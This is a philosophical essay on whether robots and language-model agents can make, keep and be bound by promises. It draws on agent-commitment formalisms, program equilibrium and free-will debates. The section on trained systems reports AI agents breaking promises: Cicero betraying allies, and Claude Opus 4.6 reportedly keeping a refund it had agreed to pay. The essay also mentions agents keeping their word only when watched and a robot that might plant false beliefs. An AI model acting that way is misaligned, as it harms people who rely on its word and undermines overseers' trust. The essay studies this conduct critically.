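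Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of this world to compare bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every step. They varied how fast the world changed and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared.

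In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and scored more for using tiles that matched the shape of the hole. Pollack tested each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change in 51 runs, each lasting 80,000 ticks of the simulated clock. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

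The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its lead was small in the slowest world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. The lead was statistically significant except in the slowest world, where scores varied too much from run to run, and in the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. In a faster world there are more distractions and less time to consider them, so ignoring them helps more. But the agent also completes fewer of its tasks, so each opportunity it ignores is a bigger loss.

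The two studies disagree about worlds that change quickly, where Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did worse. This may be because the studies used different versions of filtering, or because Pollack's world gave the agent more to think about. They agree that an agent can gain by refusing to reconsider, even though it will sometimes pass up something better. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine that holds to a plan must be badly designed. It is weaker evidence about promises, because the committed agent in Tileworld gains by its own score and no one else is relying on it.

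### From a persistent goal to a promise

Cohen and Levesque's formula describes the beliefs and goals of only one agent, the robot. The nurse's wishes play no part unless the designer includes them in the optional extra condition. Even then, only the robot's belief about her wishes matters. If the robot wrongly concludes that she no longer needs the linen, it may drop the goal without breaking any rule, although she never released the robot from the commitment.

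The missing creditor also matters when a goal becomes impossible. After the fire in the laundry, the single-minded robot drops its goal and turns to its next task. It has done nothing irrational, but the nurse still expects linen at noon and could have borrowed some from another ward if she had known. People who find that they can't keep a promise normally have to say so. Cohen and Levesque, with José Nunes, later added a similar requirement for teams. A member who discovers that the shared goal is impossible acquires a new goal of telling the others.

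Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which separate programs deal with one another, needed something closer to a contract. A program that buys parts for a factory cannot look inside the seller's program to see what it intends, and the two may belong to competing companies. The computer scientist Munindar Singh and others therefore represent a commitment as a relation with four places:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

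In a commitment written C(debtor, creditor, condition, content), the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the content if the condition is met. For example, C(robot, nurse, she orders by eleven, linen on the ward by noon) means that the robot owes the nurse linen by noon if she orders it by eleven. If she orders at half past ten, the robot then owes her the linen unconditionally. It discharges the commitment if the linen is on the ward by noon and violates it otherwise. Neither outcome depends on what the robot believes or ever intended, which is consistent with the point that insincere promises also bind.

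The scheme gives the two parties different powers. The creditor can *release* the debtor, which ends the commitment without a violation. The debtor can *cancel*, but the rules of the system usually penalize this, for example by creating a new commitment to pay compensation. The creditor can also assign her claim to another nurse, who then receives the linen. The debtor can delegate the task to another robot, in which case the rules must specify whether the first robot is still responsible if the second fails.

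A public record of what the robot owes to whom is much closer to the strict definition of commitment than a persistent goal is. It includes a creditor with authority over the matter, and the commitment begins with a message that both parties can see. Whether such a record amounts to a real obligation is a separate question, which depends on what kinds of agent can have obligations at all. The record also does not make the robot do what it owes. A robot could correctly record its obligation to the nurse, move furniture instead, and then correctly record the violation. To keep promises, a robot needs both the record and something like a filter that lets the record limit what it does, and the hospital robot has small-scale versions of both.

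### Letting others read the code

A robot with a record and a filter may keep every promise without anyone believing it. But unlike a human, a machine can let others read the program that will make the decision.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this makes possible in a 2004 paper on what he called "program equilibrium". Take the two bank robbers again, who serve two years each if both keep quiet and eleven each if both talk. They play once, and no court will enforce a deal between them. Now suppose that each robber has to hand the decision to a computer program, and that each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One robber submits this program:

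*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep quiet. Otherwise, talk.*

If his partner submits the same text, both programs keep quiet and the robbers serve two years each. If the partner submits any other program, the texts differ, so the first program talks. The partner then serves eleven years if his program talks and twelve if it keeps quiet. Neither robber can gain by changing his program alone, so the pair of identical programs is an equilibrium.

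Reading the code does not guarantee cooperation. If one robber submits a program that always talks, the other can do no better than talk too, so mutual betrayal is still an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's program is also very fragile, because if one robber adds a blank line to his copy, the texts no longer match and both serve eleven years. Later designs avoid this by examining what the other program would do, for example by searching for a proof that it will cooperate.

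The more serious practical problem is making sure that the program on display is the one that will run, and that nobody can change it in between. A company could publish a negotiating program that looks honest and then use another. Some technical measures help, such as running the program on a system that neither party controls. When these measures work, the machine's commitment is more credible than a human's. The nurse can check the hospital robot's commitment by reading its filter, whereas people have to judge from reputation and facial expressions whether somebody is one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

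But she gains only a reliable forecast, which she could have without a promise. The robbers' programs involve no acknowledged assurance, and neither robber can release the other. Program equilibrium solves the credibility problem that Hume and Schelling described, but it leaves out the part of a promise that the four-place relation records.

### When a robot would choose to bind itself

In all these designs, an engineer decides that the machine will have commitments. Two recent papers give conditions under which a machine that nobody had told to make promises would have its own reason to make them. Both concern a robot whose only objective is to increase human power, defined as people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The robot doesn't know anyone's actual goal and doesn't try to find out.

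Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, illustrate the idea with two buttons. A person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and the robot doesn't know which. It can do one of the tasks straight away. It can promise to do A if she presses button 1 and B if she presses button 2. Or it can let her press a button without telling her what the buttons do.

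Her power depends on her chance of getting A if she wants A and her chance of getting B if she wants B. It is the logarithm to base 2 of the sum of the squares of these chances. Squaring favours reliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2 as the exponent. If the robot simply does A, the chances are 1 and 0, the sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits. If the buttons have no labels, she can only guess. If the robot reacts to her guess, each chance is one half, the sum is also one half and her power is −1 bit. If the robot has committed itself and she presses the right button, both chances are 1, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit, the highest of the three, so the robot commits.

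The robot does so only if it thinks she will use the information well. If she presses the right button with probability *p*, the sum is 2*p*², and *p* must be above about 0.71 for this to beat simply doing A. If she presses the wrong button a third of the time, the robot would do better by this measure to pick a task itself.

The result depends heavily on how the robot models people. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that a person expects the worst of every action the robot has not ruled out, so ruling actions out always looks helpful. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not its realism. The assumption makes no difference in the two-button case, because a person who expected the average instead of the worst would still have to guess.

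Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do without the pessimism. They consider one perfectly rational person, who gives some probability to every action that the robot has not ruled out and whose goals do not depend on whether it commits. The robot maximises her power fully and can bind itself at the start to any complete plan that involves no randomness. They argue that, under these assumptions, the robot can do no better than commit at once to the plan it would have followed anyway. The core of the proof is that the commitment does not change what the robot does, so the person can still do whatever she would have done without the commitment. But she now knows what the robot will do, and can often choose something better.

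This shows that announcing the plan is at least as good as keeping quiet about it. A different commitment could still be better, and the two-button case suggests that one sometimes is. If the person is guessing between unlabelled buttons, the robot's best silent plan is to do A whatever she presses, which gives her 0 bits. Committing to that plan still gives her 0 bits, while committing to labelled buttons gives her 1, so the most useful promises may be the ones that change what the robot does.

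In the 2026 paper, the robot also chooses how many times a person must confirm an order before it acts. Suppose she makes a mistake 10% of the time and values an outcome 1% less for each step it is delayed. If the robot obeys her first order, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is about 0.89. If it commits to waiting for one confirmation, the figure rises to 0.96, and a second confirmation would lower it slightly. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation, and because it is bound by its commitment, she can rely on it to obey once she has confirmed.

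Both papers assume that binding is possible. In their models, a commitment removes actions from the robot's list of options, just as Schelling's driver gives up the option to swerve by throwing away the steering wheel. The papers therefore explain why a robot might want such a device, but not how it would resist temptation without one. The robot's interest in being predictable also has limits. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might give people false beliefs about *one another* where this would increase those people's measured power. The evidence on commitment is all mathematical so far. In the 2025 paper's one simulation, the robot learned to unlock a door for a human in all five training runs, but the task did not involve making commitments.

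### Trained systems

When an agent built on a language model tells a customer that it will send a refund, that sentence becomes part of the text it processes before its next action, and its training makes some actions more likely than others given that text. It may well keep the promise, since people in its training data often keep theirs and its developers probably rewarded it for being reliable. But it usually has no list of debts and no filter that removes options that would break the promise. In a long task, the system may even drop the promise when it shortens its record of earlier messages to save space.

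Meta's Cicero, a 2022 program that plays the board game Diplomacy, is an early example of what can go wrong. Players negotiate alliances that no rule enforces. Cicero used one component to plan its moves and a language model to write messages that matched the plan, so its messages were meant to be true when it sent them. But it kept replanning during the game, and nothing held it to its earlier messages. If it found a better plan, it could attack a player it had promised to support. Cicero therefore had something like sincerity without persistence, and the first horn describes it fairly well.

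More capable models can also break commitments. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had agreed to refund a customer for an expired snack and then decided to keep the money. Its instructions were to make as much money as it could, and the refund was only a few dollars. No programmer had ranked profit above promises, but the agent behaved much as a program built only to maximise profit would.

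Developers can filter such a model's actions through a separate program that records each promise as a four-place commitment and blocks any payment or email that conflicts with it. This is easy for a promise to refund a fixed sum by a fixed date. It is much harder for a promise to "keep spending down this month", because something has to judge whether a given purchase breaks it. If another language model makes that judgement, the filter will let through some purchases that break the promise or block some that don't, and nobody can fully predict which.

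We can't tell from one broken promise about a snack how often these agents keep their word, and even a rate can mislead. Suppose an agent promises to cooperate in a game and then does so 90% of the time. If it also cooperates 88% of the time when it has promised nothing, the promise has made almost no difference. A good test should therefore give the agent the same choice with and without an earlier promise, and vary how much it can gain by breaking its word. If the agent always breaks its promise once the gain is large enough, it resembles the hospital robot with a penalty. If it keeps its promise however large the gain, but takes the gain as soon as the other party releases it, it behaves like the robot with a filter, even though no filter was built into it.

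## Keeping a commitment or merely following a program

Suppose an agent turns down every better offer until the person it promised releases it. According to the second horn of the objection, this is still not a commitment, because the agent only does what its program or training makes it do. The critic says the hospital robot brings the linen because of its filter, not because it promised the nurse. But both explanations could be true.

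### Two explanations of the same errand

Susie fetches the kids because she promised Jennifer she would. She also fetches them because her parents brought her up to keep her word, and because of what went on in her brain. Her upbringing explains why promises matter to her, and the promise explains why she is at the school this afternoon instead of at the party. Even if we found out everything about her childhood, we wouldn't conclude that the promise played no part in her decision.

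Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, similarly divides the explanation of a machine's behaviour into a "structuring" cause, its programming, and a "triggering" cause, supplied by its surroundings. The hospital robot's filter explains why promises affect what it does, and its exchange with the nurse explains why it is on her ward at noon. The filter alone does not explain why the robot is there, since the same filter would have sent it elsewhere if it had made a different promise.

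A program and a commitment are sometimes competing explanations of what a robot does. Suppose a robot brings linen to the ward at noon every day because of a fixed timetable. If it tells the nurse that it will come, its promise doesn't explain why it comes, because it would have come anyway. The same can happen with people. If Frank promises a friend to be at the cinema at eight, but already has a ticket for the eight o'clock showing, the promise may not be why he goes. The second horn is therefore right about some machines, but knowing that a machine has a program isn't enough to tell whether it is one of them.

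Pointing out that the program is deterministic does not help the objection either. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should instead ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that chooses between alternatives. The nurse has such a reason if she can explain and predict the robot's movements better by citing what it has promised than without mentioning promises.

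### Taking the promise away

One way to tell whether a promise makes a difference is to give an agent the same choice with and without the promise, as in the counterfactual test from the discussion of trained systems. The test should also include a case where the nurse releases the robot from its promise, and one where she obtained the promise by deceit, say by telling the robot that her ward had run out of linen when the cupboard was full. Most people think a promise obtained by deceit does not bind. In each case the furniture job is available, and the robot scores it higher than the linen job.

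| Robot | Promise in force | No promise | Nurse releases it | It discovers her lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | Brings linen | Brings linen | Brings linen | Brings linen |
| Filter | Brings linen | Moves furniture | Moves furniture | Brings linen |
| Filter with a rule about deceit | Brings linen | Moves furniture | Moves furniture | Moves furniture |

The timetable robot fails the test. The plain filter robot does better because it brings the linen only when it has promised to, but it treats every promise in its record as binding, however the nurse obtained it. Engineers can add a rule that cancels promises obtained by lies. A critic may object that this is only more programming, but children also have to learn that they needn't keep a promise they were tricked into making, such as a promise to give away their lunch.

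The test has to be more careful for language models, because the mere appearance of the word "linen" earlier in the conversation may make the model more likely to deliver linen. We should therefore compare a promise with a prediction that linen will arrive at noon, and with a private note in which the model plans to bring some. If all three have the same effect, the model isn't responding to the promise as a promise. We should also include cases where nobody would notice a breach, since an agent that keeps its word only when watched may be responding to being watched. Some cases should also be unusual enough that the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer, such as one where the nurse says "Oh, don't bother" sarcastically and so doesn't release the model from its promise.

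An agent that passes every part of this test acts because of its promise in one ordinary sense, since the promise makes a difference to what it does. That is enough to refute the claim that it acts on its program *and not* on the commitment, but it doesn't show that the agent understands promises. A vending machine hands over a chocolate bar only if someone pays, and returns the coins if she cancels, but it hasn't promised her anything. The machine responds only to coins and buttons, though, whereas an agent that dealt sensibly with lies, sarcasm and changed circumstances would be much harder to describe without mentioning promises. Even so, passing would not prove that the agent cares about the nurse or owes her anything. Failing one part of the test isn't conclusive either, because some scrupulous people keep even promises they were tricked into making.

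### Acting for a reason

The critic can now restate the second horn using another of Sandis's distinctions, between a reason *why* something happens and a reason *for which* somebody acts. If somebody oversleeps and misses a lecture, oversleeping is a reason why she missed it, but not the reason for which she missed it. If she keeps oversleeping and sees her doctor about it, oversleeping is the reason for which she goes. Similarly, a flat battery may be a reason why the linen is late. The counterfactual test shows that the promise is a reason why the robot comes. The critic can ask whether the promise is also a reason for which the robot comes, meaning a consideration that the robot takes to count in favour of coming.

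Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a machine can act for reasons even if someone who knows its program can predict everything it does. He defines an action as behaviour with two kinds of explanation, one by physical or computational mechanisms and one by reasons we can sensibly attribute to the agent. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. Hooker imagines a household robot that has not done the dishes. When he asks why, it explains that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it gets a rustproof coating. He thinks that if he can routinely have such conversations with the robot, he can reasonably regard it as an agent.

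The robot might be making up its reasons, as people do, and language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. We can use the counterfactual test here too, by giving the robot its coating and seeing whether it does the dishes. If it finds another excuse, rust was probably not the reason.

Hooker also holds that all genuine actions are ethical, which is much less plausible. Someone who lies because it is convenient relies on others believing him, but nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and so cannot explain what he does. But if a man borrows money by falsely promising to repay it, we can explain that he did it because he wanted the money. One can accept Hooker's two kinds of explanation without accepting this conclusion.

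MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that a full moral agent needs more than reasons that fit its behaviour. It must be able to choose something because it is arguably right, justify its choice, answer objections, and learn from others and from experience when it is wrong. It must also have ends of its own. These conditions help with the question about promises. If the robot can say why its promise to the nurse matters more than the furniture, changes its mind when given a good reason, and treats the next case accordingly, it is hard to say what else it would need to take the promise as a reason.

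MacIntosh also denies that following rules makes robots very different from people. He argues that much of the most important part of moral life is trying to discipline ourselves to follow rules, and engineers could program such rules into a machine. When Susie feels like going to the party, she tries to make herself do what the filter robot does anyway. If reliably following the rule that promises must be kept makes a robot defective, then Susie is trying to acquire the same defect. However, MacIntosh thinks that anyone who understands what law is knows that people should sometimes break it, and the same is surely true of promises.

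He nevertheless doubts that a machine without feelings could be a full moral agent, because it would not care whether it achieved its ends. How much this matters seems to depend on what the agent promises. Delivering the clean sheets the nurse needs does not require feelings. But MacIntosh thinks proper palliative care requires compassion, so a robot that promised to look after a dying patient might be unable to give everything it had promised.

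### Whose act is it?

A more radical critic denies that the robot performs acts of its own. *Machine Intentions* describes the sceptic's intuition that a Mars rover's actions merely extend the agency of its designers. On this view, Rackham's agreement with a museum visitor would really be between the visitor and the museum or its engineers.

The philosopher Susan Wolf's "perfect android", which *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses in detail, is an extreme example. The android seems human in every way, but a programmer determines all its choices and thoughts, and stays connected to it to adjust its responses from day to day or even moment to moment. Wolf contrasts "reactive attitudes" such as gratitude and resentment with the "objective attitude" a mechanic takes towards a car. She concludes that only the objective attitude is appropriate towards the android, because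 it is just a vehicle for its programmer's plans.

*Wolf's Argument* replies that this android has an operator rather than a programmer in the usual sense, and resembles a remotely controlled submarine. Resenting it makes sense because its agency is the operator's. If the android promised the nurse some linen, the operator would be making the promise, just as if he had telephoned her. We can therefore learn little from this case about a robot that someone programs and then leaves to run on its own.

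The essay gives another example of such robots. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs up strings and pulleys so that a gun fires at anyone who opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that recognises faces and learns who his friends are by watching whom he talks to. When a substitute postman turns up, the robot kills him. The essay concludes that the robot, like the strings, has only agency derived from Ted, because Ted belongs in a secure hospital and the robot on the scrap heap. It also holds that machines that learn by reward and punishment have only agency derived from whoever rewards and punishes them.

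Ted is certainly to blame, but the example is persuasive largely because the robot can do so little. It can't ask the postman who he is, or consider whether Ted is being unreasonable. Extending the conclusion to every trained machine would also extend it to children, since parents and teachers train them with rewards and punishments. If such training makes a robot's agency derivative, it should make Susie's derivative too, and the essay does not explain why it wouldn't.

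### Where the values came from

The critic has a better argument, which starts from people whose minds others have tampered with. Derk Pereboom describes four versions of Professor Plum, who in each one reasons selfishly and decides to kill White. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, include them in a survey of such arguments:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks the matter over, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill.
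2. They programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason this way.
3. He grew up in a selfish society that taught him to reason this way.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Michael McKenna reverses the argument, saying that someone with an open mind about whether Plum is responsible in the fourth case should also keep an open mind about the first.

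A programmed robot looks most like Plum in the second case. But a critic who wants to exclude only robots cannot use Pereboom's whole argument, because it also excludes people if determinism is true. The critic needs to find a difference between the second case and the fourth. Denying that human choices are determined may not be enough, since De Marco and Cyr describe manipulated agents who seem not to be responsible even though chance plays a part in what they do.

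Matheson (2018) argues in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* that the real threat comes from the manipulated agents themselves, who seem to have every ability that responsibility requires and yet seem not to be responsible. A critic of robots can also use this point, because it suggests that an engineer could give a robot all the right abilities and still leave something out.

Alfred Mele's example of two philosophers shows what that might be. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has her secretly brainwashed. Beth now has Ann's values, approves of them when she reflects on them, and enjoys her long days in the office. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two no longer differ psychologically in any relevant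 way, the difference must lie in how they came to have their values.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this idea to machines. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day give robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that such robots would still not be responsible for what they do, because engineering a character resembles what the dean does to Beth more than the way Ann got her values. They draw on Mele's notion of a "compelled" attitude, roughly one that an agent cannot get rid of and did not arrange to be stuck with. Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to erase, but Mele also considers a devil who creates an agent with certain values already fixed, and these values are compelled too.

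Hakli and Mäkelä know the standard reply that genes and upbringing shape people just as programs shape robots. They answer that the kind of influence matters, not whether there is one. A soldier's son who grows up to be a mercenary may later question his values and become a peace activist, but they doubt that a robot could do the same with the values its makers installed.

This answer is weaker than it looks. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, and they have to, because people judge cases with natural causes much as they judge cases of manipulation. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whom an electromagnetic storm turns into a killer overnight, and she seems no more responsible than someone who was brainwashed. But if a storm can compel attitudes, so can evolution. People did not choose their aversion to pain or their need for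 company, and they cannot simply get rid of them. The peace activist presumably relied on feelings like these when he turned against killing. If he can be autonomous with some fixed starting points, Hakli and Mäkelä need to explain which ones would rule out autonomy in a robot.

### Making a mechanism one's own

Harry Frankfurt holds that it does not matter where an agent's desires came from, so long as they are related in the right way when the agent acts. He therefore has to accept that nearly all victims of manipulation are responsible, which many people find hard to believe.

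John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take a middle position in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act differently when those reasons differ, and they also require that the mechanism behind the act be the agent's own. Children take responsibility for this mechanism as they gradually come to see, on the basis of evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Fischer uses this condition to distinguish two of Pereboom's cases. The mechanism isn't Plum's own if neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, but he can still become responsible if they only set him up at the beginning of his life.

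On this account, being built in a factory does not rule out a robot's making commitments. What matters is whether it later learns from experience that people rely on what it says and can fairly complain when it lets them down. Programming it to believe that it is a fair target for blame would not be enough, because the belief would not rest on evidence. A robot that had disappointed a few nurses and concluded that they could fairly blame it would have a better claim to be making commitments.

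The timing of interference also matters on the "bypassing" views discussed in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024). On these views, manipulation undermines responsibility when it bypasses a person's capacity to assess and control her own values, as the brainwashers did to Beth. De Marco and Cyr point out that such views do not explain Mele's case of Ernie, whom a goddess designs as a zygote so that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie had no capacities for her to bypass. A newly built robot is like Ernie in this respect. But if a robot promises on Monday evening to bring linen, and its developers install new values overnight, it is more like Beth. A bypassing theorist could therefore blame the robot for some broken promises and the developers for others.

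All these arguments are about responsibility, but the second horn is about why the robot does what it promised. Suppose the dean brainwashes a third, unreliable colleague so that she now takes promises very seriously. She promises to read a student's draft by Friday and stays up late on Thursday to finish it. We might not give her much credit, and the dean has behaved appallingly. But she still read the draft because she promised to, and she would not have stayed up if the student had released her from the promise on Wednesday.

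Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right that engineered agents are not responsible, it doesn't follow that they can't act because of their commitments. The critic must also claim that only responsible agents can make commitments. The brainwashed colleague is an awkward case for that claim too, because the student would surely feel entitled to complain if she forgot the draft. The dean would be in a weaker position to complain about her new habits. Patrick Todd raises a similar point about a God who creates Ernie knowing that he will kill someone, and who seems to have no standing to blame him for it. A company that built a robot to break its promises would also be in a weak position to reproach it, but the nurse would not be.

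### Does training make a difference?

In the simplest version of the second horn, a programmer writes an instruction and the robot carries it out. A trained robot has no such instruction, but several of these writers think the problem remains. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a learning robot still needs a basic aim from its makers, such as a reward function, because without one it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. If the robot cannot get rid of this aim, they argue, the behaviour rooted in it is also compelled.

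This does not describe today's language models very well. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, but the finished model can send emails and issue refunds without calculating any reward. It may have acquired the aims that its developers rewarded, or other aims that happened to produce the same behaviour. Still, the model did not choose its training and usually cannot undo it. A user may talk it out of an opinion, but the next conversation normally starts from the same trained dispositions, whereas people have more time to change and keep the changes they make.

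Training brings machines closer to people in one respect, since a model can learn about promises from many examples of people keeping, breaking and excusing them. But explicit programming can also make a promise matter in the right way, as the filter robot shows. Training can fail to do this, because a model might learn only to *say* that it keeps its promises.

Hooker does not object to either method. He thinks engineers can decide in advance what kinds of reasons a machine will act on without compromising its autonomy, because nature and society do the same to people. MacIntosh likewise notes that parents teach their children some ends and leave others to genes and experience, and he suggests that engineers could design some of a robot's ends and let it choose others based on what happens to it. The comparison has some merit, but a company chooses a robot's training partly to suit its own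 business. Parents may also have selfish plans for their children, and people tend to worry about those children's autonomy too.

### Commitment as doing one's best when conditions change

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to find out whether a system is committed to a norm, such as veganism or honesty, without first settling what the system believes or wants. The proposal does not address obligations to another person. It starts from the idea of a "resource-rational" strategy, the best one available for a given goal in a given environment within the system's constraints, including its memory, speed, energy supply and, for a language model, the text in its context.

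A system has "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal if it stays resource-rational when its constraints change. If it gets more memory, it finds a better method, and if it loses some, it finds a method that needs less and still works. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment to the goal. It is necessary because an agent that gives up as soon as things get difficult was hardly committed, and sufficient because an agent that keeps adapting to do its best does everything we expect of a committed agent.

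To test a system, one therefore makes the goal harder or easier to achieve and sees where its efforts break down. One vegan eats meat when there is nothing else on the menu, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would die first. If *B*(*x*) is the set of constraints under which *x* fails, then

*x* is more strongly committed than *y* if *B*(*x*) ⊊ *B*(*y*),

which means that *y* fails under every constraint that defeats *x*, and under others too. Some commitments cannot be ranked in this way. An agent that breaks promises only for large sums of money is neither more nor less committed than one that breaks them only when nobody is looking.

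The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from one with a built-in exception. Suppose a man and a woman both eat meat on the island, but only she thinks it is wrong. If a drug gave them both more willpower, she might refuse the meat, but he would still eat it because he never thought his principles applied to starving people.

Fleig-Goldstein uses the test to argue that behaviour produced by rewards can amount to commitment. A dog that leaves food on the table alone despite strong temptation is more committed than one that gives in at once, although training produced both kinds of behaviour. Early language models are another example. GPT-3 would say that 3 + 3 is 6 but might agree that it was 7 if the user insisted, whereas its successor, GPT-4, stuck to 6. Although developers had trained GPT-4 to please people, it had acquired some ability to disagree with them. Fleig-Goldstein counts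 this as a real but limited commitment to norms of rationality.

One weakness of the proposal is that it can be difficult to tell whether an experimenter has changed a constraint. If a robot performs as well as before, it may be working harder, or the change may have made no difference to it. Longer computing time would suggest that it is working harder. Another weakness is that the theory applies very broadly. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster is committed to toasting bread if it copes with being unplugged and orders a new loaf when it runs out, and even that a stream finding its way downhill might have a weak commitment. Neither is supposed to be a responsible agent, but a critic will say that a theory on which streams have commitments is no longer about commitment.

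Deception is another problem. According to Fleig-Goldstein, an agent that recycles only to win people's trust before betraying them is still committed to recycling, as part of its larger commitment to deceiving them. By the same reasoning, a con artist who keeps a hundred small promises to prepare for one large fraud is committed, within limits, to keeping promises. This may be an acceptable description of his behaviour, but people deciding whether to trust him would want to know those limits beforehand. Fleig-Goldstein concedes that no test can establish how an agent will behave in conditions nobody has tried.

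Committed agents should also admit their failures, and language models often do this badly. For instance, they may praise a user's observation when they should apologise for a mistake. Fleig-Goldstein replies that recognising when an apology is due takes meta-reflection. Even if that is so, an agent with this capacity might still not apologise.

For promises, the main difficulty is that a norm cannot release anybody from a commitment. If we block the lift, drain half the hospital robot's battery and hide the trolley, and it still brings the linen, it is clearly committed to delivering linen. But a robot with a fixed timetable might be just as resourceful. To find out whether the robot is keeping a promise, we have to take "keep your promises" as the goal and combine both tests, making the delivery harder in some trials and removing the promise in others. A robot committed to its promises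 should carry the linen up the stairs when the lift is blocked and the nurse is waiting, but turn back if she calls to say she no longer needs it.

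## Whether only free agents can be bound by an obligation

Suppose the hospital robot brings the linen because it promised to, and turns back if the nurse releases it from the promise. A critic can accept this and still deny that the robot ever owed her anything. Hakli denies it because he thinks robots lack the necessary autonomy. The best-known argument linking obligation to freedom comes from John Searle.

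### Searle's argument

Many reasons for acting depend on what somebody wants. If Frank wants to see a film, he has a reason to go to the cinema, and he loses that reason when he stops wanting to see it. In *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, Searle explains that promises create what he calls desire-independent reasons. If Searle has an obligation to meet someone at nine in the morning, he has a reason to go even if he doesn't feel like it, and the obligation gives him a reason to *want* to go. Promises are the most famous source of such reasons, but not the only one. If the chairman of Searle's department asks him to join a committee, he has a reason to agree, even though committees are boring and nobody will punish him for refusing.

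Searle also accepts that every action expresses a desire to perform it, so he has to explain how a reason that is not a desire can lead anyone to act. He answers that recognising an obligation gives people a rational ground for forming the desire. He says that Kant saw this problem and "cheated like crazy" in solving it, but his own solution is rather brief, since he takes it to be just a fact that human beings can form desires in this way.

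According to Searle, only creatures with language can recognise obligations. A ten-dollar bill is money only because people count it as money, and obligations likewise exist only because people represent them as existing. To do that, people need words or other symbols, such as a pile of stones used to keep score in a football game. An ape can think about a banana without symbols, because the banana exists whether or not anyone represents it, but it cannot think that it is under an obligation. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle counts the ability to create obligations and act on them among the main differences between humans and other social animals.

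This requirement does not obviously exclude agents built on language models, which use words like "owe" and "promise" competently. Searle would deny that these agents understand the words, based on his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. He has a separate argument about freedom.

Freedom is connected to the gap, which has three parts in the passage that Alfred Mele quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Susie's promise and her invitation to the party both give her reasons, but neither seems to her to settle what she will decide. After deciding to fetch the kids, she still has to set off, and then she has to keep going, since she could turn the car round at any junction. At each point, what has happened so far does not seem to her enough to cause what comes next.

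In *The ontology of human rights and obligations*, Burman argues that people who recognise an obligation have bound their will to do something whether or not they want to, and that they must have been free to bind it.

Searle considers unconscious robots in *Making the Social World* while discussing the gap. He treats the construction of a society as an engineering problem and concludes that obligations count against a computational view of consciousness. However, an unconscious robot cannot experience the gap, so if it seems unable to owe anybody anything, we still have to find out whether this is because it isn't free or because it isn't conscious.

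### Real freedom or the experience of it

The gap is first of all an experience, which Searle thinks convinces people that they are free. But he holds that they *are* free only if the experience is accurate, so the causes in Susie's brain must really leave her decision open. He proposes that consciousness gets this openness from quantum physics without the randomness.

Nobody knows whether the brain works like this. Mele cites David Hodgson for the view that neurons are too hot, wet and massive for quantum effects to make a practical difference, and notes that the neurobiologist Benjamin Libet considered the question open. If obligations require a real gap, it is also an open question whether Susie owes it to Jennifer to fetch the kids, which is hard to believe. If neurobiologists announced that brains are deterministic, banks would keep collecting mortgage payments, and few borrowers would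 think the news had cancelled their debts. A free-will sceptic might say that borrowers who defaulted did not deserve blame, but they would still owe the money.

Searle could reply that determinism would leave borrowers without free will and therefore without obligations. But as Mele points out, Searle excludes compatibilism by definition, without arguing against it. The reply also fits poorly with his theory of institutions, which says that obligations exist as long as people recognise or accept them. People could accept each other's obligations in a deterministic world. They might have to believe that they were free, but the belief would not have to be true.

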